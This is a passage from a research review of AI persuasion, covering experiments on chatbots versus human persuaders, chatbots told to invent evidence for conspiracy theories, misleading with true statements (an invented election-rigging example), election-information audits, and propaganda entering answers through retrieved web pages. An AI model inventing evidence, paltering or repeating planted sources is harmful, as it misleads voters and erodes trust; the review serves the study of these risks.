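The loss of accuracy from persuasion training itself was smaller. Adding the scoring model to the freely available models lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive. In the last experiment, the scoring model made the companies' own models slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy, so the trade-off appears avoidable.

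The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of language model, prompt, training and personalisation. These had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across all conversations.

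Inaccurate claims may simply have come along with the larger number of claims, rather than helping to persuade people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they asked it for real facts. This is only weak evidence, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account.

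### Models against expert humans

If persuasion depends on supplying many claims quickly, a model should have an advantage over even a very skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged text messages with either a model or a human persuader, without being told which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three experiments on political issues, all the models were given the facts-and-evidence prompt. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a nonpolitical topic.

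The first human persuaders were 132 ordinary members of an online panel. The researchers then ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people to find talented amateurs, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the models. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

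| Persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models were more persuasive than every human group. No individual amateur or debater had an estimated effect within four points of the models' effect. Among people who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48 percent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent, depending on the group, after talking with a human.

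43 of the debaters returned for the coaching and spent eight hours with a tool based on the models that had beaten them. They could practise against a model, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. The models' lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, both measured within a single experiment. But the debaters improved by only about one point, which could have been due to chance.

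Some of the rules favored the models. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send machine-written text, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the results do not show how a model would compare with a friend or a family doctor. All the conversations took place in text, while canvassers mostly work in person.

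### Slowing the model down

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues added a version limited to human length and speed to find out how much these differences mattered.

Delaying the replies was simple, but the models did not reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the requested length every day to bring each model's final average to 51 words. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment, they would have asked it for 42 from then on. The final average was 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

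Slowing the models down cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and erased their lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference between the two was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Conversations lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 at full speed, so the loss did not come from people leaving early.

People's ratings suggest why the models lost their advantage. When the researchers slowed the models down, people rated their arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned correspondingly less. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell about half as much. The slower models also seemed more human, but that evidently did not make up for the lost information.

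This is strong evidence that speed and length give the models their lead, because the researchers deliberately changed both and otherwise left the models and their instructions alone. It is weaker evidence about the effect of claims in particular, because the slower models not only made fewer claims but also wrote fewer words and took longer to reply. A long, instant reply might impress people, or leave them little time to think of objections, whatever it contains.

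Two further results suggest that the number of claims matters more than length. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers analyzed the number of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion. But the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, and persuaders that make more claims may be better in other ways.

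The coached debaters show that persuasiveness depends on more than the number of claims. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, implies that they made fewer than five per conversation. The slowed-down models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were therefore more persuasive on average, perhaps because they picked better arguments or explained them more fully.

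Even if the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open:

- Each claim may add a little to the case, so that more claims produce a larger total.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them individually.

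These explanations have different consequences for a voter. Under the first, the chatbot is informing people, as long as its claims are true. Under the second, a model that knew in advance which argument would work could leave out the rest, although the small gains from personalisation suggest current models are not good at predicting this. The third is the most worrying, because weak or repetitive claims would work almost as well as good ones.

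Participants could hardly tell how accurate their conversation partners were, even though some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Participants' sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones were.

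### Donations

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity because the fundraising firm had collected more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from the firm, or with a model about an unrelated topic. Each then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity.

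Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking with the model and 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The model persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from donors giving larger amounts.

The result was not certain in advance, because earlier research on petitions and donations had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. For that reason, the researchers had changed the model's instructions to ask for concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The experiment does not show how the model would have done with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt. The stakes were also very low. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from setting up a monthly payment, and even more different from changing a vote.

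### Five to ten months later

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the three experiments on political opinions rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and that remaining effect could be due to chance. The models' lead over the humans was still detectable, at 1.5 points.

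About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus. Those who had talked with the model gave about as much as those who had talked with a canvasser, and neither group gave detectably more than the control group.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. This is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the argument is much weaker for the other 11, which could have been real changes of mind that wore off or answers people never quite meant. The follow-up is also evidence against the idea that models persuade by overwhelming people before they can think. Opinions formed that way should fade faster, but 14 percent of the models' original effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders' effect.

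In the earlier follow-ups, between a quarter and two fifths of the effect remained after about a month. The follow-ups used different models and issues, so their figures can't be combined into a single curve, but all indicate a large and fairly quick decline. A campaign that held its conversations in the spring would have lost most of their effect by an autumn election. It could talk with the same voters again, but the researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work.

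## Whether false claims persuade as well as true ones

Persuasive chatbots work largely by making many claims, and people can hardly tell which ones are wrong, so the truth may give a persuader no advantage. Testing this means comparing how far a language model moves beliefs when it argues for a true conclusion and for a false one with equal skill and effort. If it argues less forcefully for the false one, or refuses to argue for it, the truth will look more persuasive than it is.

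The optimistic argument is that true claims have an advantage because they are easier to support with evidence. A true conclusion usually has more facts supporting it, those facts are consistent with each other, and follow-up questions tend to turn up more of them. A persuader arguing for a false conclusion has to stretch or invent evidence and keep the inventions consistent, and some of them will contradict what the listener already knows.

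The pessimistic argument is that better evidence helps only if the listener can recognise it. Few people look up sources in the middle of a chat, so an invented statistic can persuade as well as a real one. It can even persuade better, because it can be made to answer a person's exact doubt, which a real fact may address only roughly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, raised the possibility that lies make more compelling arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model fabricate information, but that test was too weak to settle the question.

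### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested only *debunking*, or persuasion toward the truth. In their study, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and tried over three rounds of conversation to persuade the person that the theory was false. A control group chatted with it about something else, such as firefighters or whether dogs are better than cats.

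On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and the effect had not shrunk. The effect of the political conversations in earlier experiments shrank by more than half in about a month. Perhaps believers in a conspiracy theory rarely hear a detailed answer to their own evidence, while voters soon hear the other side again, but nobody has tested that explanation.

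A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About one participant in 80 named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, and the chatbot did not reduce belief in these. This is weak evidence that the chatbot could persuade people only when the facts supported its case, because it comes from only about two dozen people and the margin of error is very large.

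The results do not seem to depend on special trust in machines. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that debunking also works when people think the chatbot is human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that chatbots reduce belief in conspiracy theories about health despite being recognisable as AI.

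### Talking people into them

Costello and colleagues called the comparison between true and false content a key open question. Researchers have since studied it in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the prompt allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

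The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that a research group had retrained to stop refusing requests, and the second used the standard version. In both, the chatbot was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. The fourth experiment used four newer models, and the table covers the three that usually argued the side they were given.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for the theory |
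|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |

The three models raised belief by an average of 20.1 points when persuading in one direction and lowered it by 20.3 when persuading in the other. A larger share of false claims did not go with more persuasion. Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief most, while Gemini made the largest share and raised it least. But three models are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to establish a pattern.

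None of the four experiments had a group that discussed a neutral topic, so the figures include any change that would have happened anyway. That change was probably small, since belief in the control groups of the 2024 experiments fell by only 1 to 3 percent. A more basic problem is that conspiracy theories are not always false. One of the common topics was the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which nobody has shown to be false. The experiments also deliberately used undecided participants, so the results may not apply to people who firmly reject a theory.

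People with more trust in AI moved further in both directions, and frequent AI users moved less. Party and ideology were not reliably related to how far people moved.

Debunking's one advantage in changing beliefs was that it produced more very large shifts, such as those of 40 points or more. Since the averages were similar, the chatbots arguing for the theories must have made up the difference with smaller shifts. A shift of 40 points is more likely than a smaller one to move somebody from one side of a question to the other, so the effects on decisions may differ even though the averages were similar.

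Corrections also worked. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have made things up, then talked with a new chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. They typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The fourth experiment gave the same kind of correction to people who had heard the case against a theory, and the effect of the debunking persisted, which suggests that people weren't simply agreeing with whichever chatbot spoke last.

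However, the correcting chatbot received the full transcript of the first conversation and the instructions behind it, and it replied within minutes. Someone trying to correct what a campaign said in a private text conversation would have neither the transcript nor the instructions, and might not know that the conversation had taken place.

### When the listener knows part of the answer

Quiz questions make a cleaner test because nobody disputes the answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten questions. A persuader tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People working alone got 70.2 percent right. Those paired with Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.4 percent right when it argued for the correct answer and 55.1 percent when it argued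 for the wrong one.

Truthful arguments had a clear advantage over deceptive ones when their effects are measured as a share of the answers they could change. Claude's truthful arguments removed about 41 percent of the errors people made alone, and its deceptive ones removed about 22 percent of their correct answers. Deception still had the larger effect on overall accuracy, a loss of 15.1 percentage points against a gain of 12.2, because people already knew most of the answers, which left far more correct answers to spoil than errors to fix. In a second experiment, truthful arguments from the model DeepSeek v3 removed about 34 percent of errors, and its deceptive ones removed about 23 percent of correct answers.

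Participants also became less likely to agree with Claude over time when it argued for wrong answers. Their agreement fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each successive question, but showed no clear decline when Claude argued for right answers.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the chatbot always argued against the student's answer to a question they had felt very unsure of. It persuaded the student 82 percent of the time when it was wrong and 76 percent when it was right, a difference that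 could be due to chance.

The first conversation in each session was about a question the student had felt sure of. Across the first two experiments, when the chatbot disagreed with the student in that conversation, it persuaded them 84 percent of the time if it was right and 57 percent if it was wrong. True claims were therefore more persuasive than false ones when people had some knowledge to test them against. This fits the optimistic argument, but it offers little protection to a voter reading about an obscure ballot measure for the first time.

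Being confident in a correct answer only partly protected students from persuasion. In the third experiment, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to a final question that students had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot had been always right or always wrong in the four earlier conversations, and whether students learned the correct answer after each one. With that feedback, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded 67 percent of students, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 percent. Without feedback, students did not learn to distrust a chatbot that had misled them four times in a row, and the figures were 38 and 48 percent, which did not differ significantly.

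Liu and colleagues' participants became warier, perhaps because they answered twice as many questions and recognised some of the wrong answers. People have fewer chances to recognise errors in political arguments. As Jones and colleagues point out, people usually ask chatbots about things they do not know, and some political questions never get a decisive answer.

### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

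In the third conspiracy experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and instructed it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its debunking worked as well as before, but its arguments for the conspiracy theories became much less persuasive.

Part of the drop came from the about 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not make the case at all. In many of these, the model started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The rest came from weaker arguments. When GPT-4o did argue for a theory, its effect was 64 percent of what it had been without the accuracy instruction.

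The researchers compared chatbots with and without the instruction across separate experiments, rather than randomly assigning people to one or the other. Participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two. But debunking had much the same effect in all three, so a general difference in how persuadable the participants were is an unlikely explanation.

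GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern in the fourth experiment without any instruction to be accurate. It was told to promote the theory and allowed to invent evidence, but it promoted the theory in only 21 percent of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and in some it refused. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average, and under 4 percent of the model's claims were false. The other three models promoted the theory in 88 to 97 percent of conversations.

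### Misleading with true statements

The accuracy instruction made the case for conspiracy theories less persuasive but did not eliminate its effect. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points with the instruction and by about 11 without it. Psychologists call the use of true statements to create a false impression *paltering*.

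Suppose a chatbot wants a voter to believe that officials rigged a county election against a candidate called Reed. It makes four statements:

- Officials stopped counting at one in the morning, with Reed in the lead.
- When they resumed, Reed fell behind and lost.
- The company that made the counting machines had donated to the winner's party.
- The county refused to let Reed's lawyers open the machines.

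In this invented case, all four statements are true. The chatbot leaves out that the county had announced the overnight break weeks earlier, and that the remaining ballots were postal votes, which had favoured the winner's party for years. It also leaves out that the company had donated the same amount to Reed's party, and that a hand count of every paper ballot had confirmed the result.

An instruction to be accurate applies to each statement the chatbot makes, and here none of them is false. The voter draws a false conclusion that the chatbot never has to state.

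A stricter prompt could require the chatbot to include any fact that might change a reasonable person's mind. Somebody would then have to decide which facts those are, and the chatbot would have to look for evidence against its own case. The rule would also restrict honest persuaders, since a debunking chatbot would break it by leaving out the most puzzling evidence for a theory.

### What people were willing to post

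Participants in the fourth conspiracy experiment wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points.

Arguing for the theory had much less effect on posting than debunking it. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and did not clearly change with Gemini. In conversations where the chatbot argued the side it was given, debunking had about three times as large an effect on what people were willing to post.

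Private belief moved about equally in both directions, so it does not explain this difference. The gap was just as large among people whose belief had not moved the chatbot's way. People may be more careful about a claim that could turn out to be false when their reputation is at stake. If they behave the same way with real posts, false beliefs from a chatbot would spread less readily from person to person than corrections would. The same caution would protect an election less, because a secret ballot lets people act on a belief without defending it in public.

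### Rumours about current events and elections

The debunking chatbot of 2024 could often draw on decades of investigation into old conspiracy theories, but a rumour about an election may be only a few days old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) therefore ran experiments within days of two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments had 472 and 1,042 participants respectively, all with conspiratorial views of the event.

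A conversation with a debunking chatbot lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did. These effects are about half the size of those for older theories.

After the assassination attempt on Trump, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. The chatbot relied less on facts than it had with older theories, and more on advising patience, asking questions and recommending credible sources. This shows that a chatbot can lower belief in a theory without much evidence against it. The same appeals might also make people doubt a true account before evidence is available, but the experiments did not test this. The chatbot also made factual errors, wrongly telling people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered.

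Evidence of a lasting benefit was mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Among people who answered a new survey, those who had talked with the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

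*Prebunking* means answering a false claim before people see it. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,432 registered American voters in the twelve days before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o provided the material, as a short article for about a tenth of the participants and as a scripted chatbot conversation for the rest. The prebunking material addressed claims either that non-citizens were voting in large numbers or that the voter rolls were full of dead people. The control group received material on neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

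On a scale from 0 to 10, prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points. About a week after the election, when 4,385 of the participants answered again, the difference was 0.20 points. Both effects are small compared with those of the debunking conversations, even allowing for the shorter scale. But these participants were a broad sample of voters, many of whom had never believed the rumours, so their agreement had less room to fall. The effect was similar among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

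Agreement fell more for the rumours that the material had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance to election rumours. Another possible reason is that participants had just read two articles promoting the rumours they were warned about, and none promoting the others.

The chatbot was not clearly better than the article at reducing belief in the rumours, although only 624 people received the article, too few to detect a small difference. Prebunking also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points before the election. After the election the difference was 0.08 points, no longer distinguishable from zero. By then people knew who had won, and Republicans' confidence had risen relative to Democrats' by several times prebunking's original effect.

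## Ordinary chatbots as voters' source of election information

Researchers told nearly all the chatbots in these experiments to change somebody's mind. ChatGPT has no such instruction when a voter asks it how to register or which candidates are running for county judge, but if it gives the wrong deadline, the voter can still miss the chance to vote.

### How many voters ask, and what they ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day (Pew Research Center, 2026). Far fewer seem to use them for elections. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Pew survey from late October 2026 in which 8 percent of voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026) reports that 15 percent of registered voters said in May that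 they were likely to use one to learn about candidates.

Questions about politics in general, rather than elections, find higher chatbot use. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56 percent of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44 percent do at least occasionally. People may well ask a chatbot about a tariff or a court ruling without thinking of it as election research.

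Chatbots also remain a minor source compared with ordinary search. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 37 percent of respondents said they go first to an internet search to check whether news about the midterms is true, and 4 percent said they go first to a chatbot. But Google often puts an AI-written summary above its links. In the Caucus AI poll, 62 percent of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and many of them will have read a language model's answer without choosing to.

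Voters' plans to ask chatbots about elections vary with age and with whether they have chosen a party. Caucus AI found that 21 percent of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot, compared with 8 percent of those over 65. Among voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress, 9 percent expected to use one, a smaller share than among decided voters. Chatbots may therefore not reach many of the people whose votes are easiest to change, although undecided voters also expected to use every other source less.

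NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters using chatbots to research local races with little news coverage, make tables comparing candidates, and check viral claims. Some ask the chatbot to decide for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Los Angeles voter photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, and that Claude declined at first.

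Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter interviewed by NPR, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he raised immigration, it listed several positions of the sitting Republican senator. It had found less about her Democratic opponent, and wrote that it had avoided attributing standard party positions to the opponent without evidence. That was careful, but Johnson still got a detailed account of one candidate and a thin one of the other. This can happen without anyone biasing the chatbot, since incumbents usually have a longer record.

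### Why the audits disagree

Several groups tested chatbots on election questions in 2026, and their failure rates run from 0 to 90 percent.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is the most detailed study of chatbots' answers about voting procedure. In June, the institute asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and compared the answers with official sources. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, the second in January and February. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on seven products that researchers tested with popular Google searches. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*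 (2026) gives the results for election questions from a study by the company Forum AI, which had experts judge four chatbots' answers on news and current events.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | A factual error | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Inaccurate or outdated answer | 12% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | Inaccurate or outdated fact | 13.9% |
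| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete answer | 29% |
| Forum AI, elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, elections | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Much of the spread in results comes from the scoring rules. Forum AI's 90 percent failure rate counts every answer that failed any of three tests, so a correct answer could fail because it cited a foreign state's news outlet. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, by one of Forum AI's experts, has a headline saying that the tools are wrong 90 percent of the time, but the rate of factual errors was well under half of that.

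Counting the answers that contain at least one error also penalises long answers. If each claim a chatbot makes has a 97 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, about 26 percent of answers with ten claims will contain an error, and about 46 percent of answers with twenty. The same chatbot would score much better in an audit that checked only the main point of each answer.

States United found no errors in its second round of testing, but that result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The questions were routine ones about registration, election dates and polling places, and the second round covered only three states. Partway through, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which contains no factual claim that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers were of this kind. In the first round, a few months earlier, between 7 and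 8 percent of answers contained errors.

De la Fuente and colleagues, by contrast, chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute. Arizona used to give voters five business days after an election to fix a signature that officials could not match. For 2026 the limit is five calendar days, but five of the six models, all except Gemini, gave the old limit. The researchers warn that their results apply only to these higher-risk states, not to the whole country.

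Small changes in a question also affected the answers. Utah asks for a four-digit identification number on postal ballots, but officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the exception. Only 4 of 36 did when the researchers asked three broader questions about voting by post, as a voter who didn't know about the rule would have to.

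### Which model, and which language

The differences between models were larger than most differences between questions. The table gives the share of answers that de la Fuente and colleagues rated accurate and complete.

| Model | English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
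| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | More than 20 |

The researchers asked each question only once per model and language, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. They also accessed five of the models through developer APIs, which may lack the consumer apps' election safeguards. But ChatGPT also did much better than Claude in Gardner's figures, which came from different questions in October. On voting questions, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one in ten answers, Copilot in one in four and Claude in one in three. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of these findings.

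Most of the loss in Spanish came from omissions. The answers were usually right at their core but left out a deadline, an exception or a form of identification that the voter might need. De la Fuente and colleagues exclude these answers from the 12 percent that they say could seriously mislead a voter. That figure may be too low, because their definition of an incomplete answer includes omissions that could lead to a rejected ballot.

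### Procedure, news and candidates

A chatbot's score on one kind of question is a poor predictor of its score on another. Questions about voting procedure have a correct answer, an official responsible for it, and clear consequences if the voter gets it wrong. The best response is often to send the voter to the official website. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in its answers to 88 percent of States United's questions about polling places, where it could not know the voter's address, but in its answers to only 34 percent of the other questions.

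News questions are harder to score because the facts may be new or in dispute. A chatbot can do well on them and badly on procedure. The models tested by De la Fuente and colleagues refuted famous fraud stories but gave out the previous year's deadlines. When asked leading questions built on false or misleading claims, such as claims about tampering with voter rolls, the models rejected the claim in 91 percent of English answers and endorsed it in only 4 of 300. The researchers say this fits earlier findings, citing a Brennan Center report on AI and election disinformation.

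The models did better on specific fraud claims from past elections than on vaguer worries, apparently because journalists had covered those claims heavily. Five of the six models failed, in at least one language, to refute a claim about the mass collection of ballots in North Carolina.

No official source can settle whom a person should vote for, but an auditor can check whether a chatbot names everyone on the ballot. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete in 89 percent of States United's tests. Many of these failures were in Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and more still filing. A voter who relies on an incomplete list may never consider the missing candidates.

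A chatbot must also identify which races are on the voter's ballot. Wilkins describes a *Washington Post* test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, in which chatbots failed to identify the congressional district for an exact address 48 percent of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so they gave the correct district in only about two in five attempts. One guide listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not taking place.

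Evaluations need to score whether a chatbot recommends candidates separately from whether its information is accurate. According to Bot Mutiny, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when NPR's reporters pushed them. A single accuracy score would not distinguish a recommendation based on priorities the voter has stated from one the chatbot offers without asking about them.

### How false stories get into answers

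A chatbot with web access typically turns a user's question into a search, retrieves some pages, adds their text to its prompt and writes an answer from them. This lets it answer questions about events after its training ended. Anyone who gets a page retrieved can also influence the answer without access to the model.

This is easiest where reliable pages are scarce, a gap researchers call a *data void*. On the day a rumour starts, the only pages that mention it may be the ones spreading it, and a search for its exact words will find them. Networks of pro-Kremlin sites already published large numbers of articles before language models were popular, and at least one network has since used the models to publish more. Even if few people visit such a site, its claims can reach them through chatbots that retrieve its articles.

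Anchor Change argues that news publishers are widening this opening by blocking AI companies' software from their sites to protect their copyright. Other pages then make up a larger share of what a chatbot can find. Forum AI found that about 15 percent of all answers, and 35 percent of those on foreign policy, cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. Claude cited China's *Global Times* when asked what form of government the United States has. Such a citation shows that a chatbot can be unselective about its sources, though it doesn't prove that propaganda changed the answer.

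De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign of successful manipulation in the models' answers about voting procedure. About 60 percent of the models' citations went to government sites, but the type of source was a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, yet government pages made up 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38 percent of Gemini's. Answers without citations did much worse. Only a third were accurate and complete, probably because the model had relied on its training instead of searching.

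### A test with foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russian shells hit a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

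An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and all six corrected the question about the monastery. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's still debunked most of the stories, but Bing's usually failed to.

NPR then compared how often each tool left a false story unchallenged. Chatbots did so less often than search engines, and AI summaries did so more often than search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. A page with one accurate link among several false ones would therefore pass, even though a hurried reader might never open the accurate one. The chatbots' advantage over search may thus be larger in practice than NPR measured.

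With 30 questions per chatbot, a score of 75 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the test cannot rank the chatbots reliably. Google objected that the questions were rare and not typical of normal use. The stories had also all attracted NewsGuard's attention, whereas a rumour about one county's ballot boxes might have no fact-check for a chatbot to find.

Two other findings suggest that a chatbot's sources affect its accuracy. Claude's answers cited state-aligned outlets more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The political scientist Morgan Wack told NPR that in his research, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Neither finding shows how much of the failure came from the sources, since the hardest stories may also have the worst coverage.

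Some answers were partly right but might not help the reader. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake video imitating the magazine. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

### Slant in chatbots that nobody told to persuade

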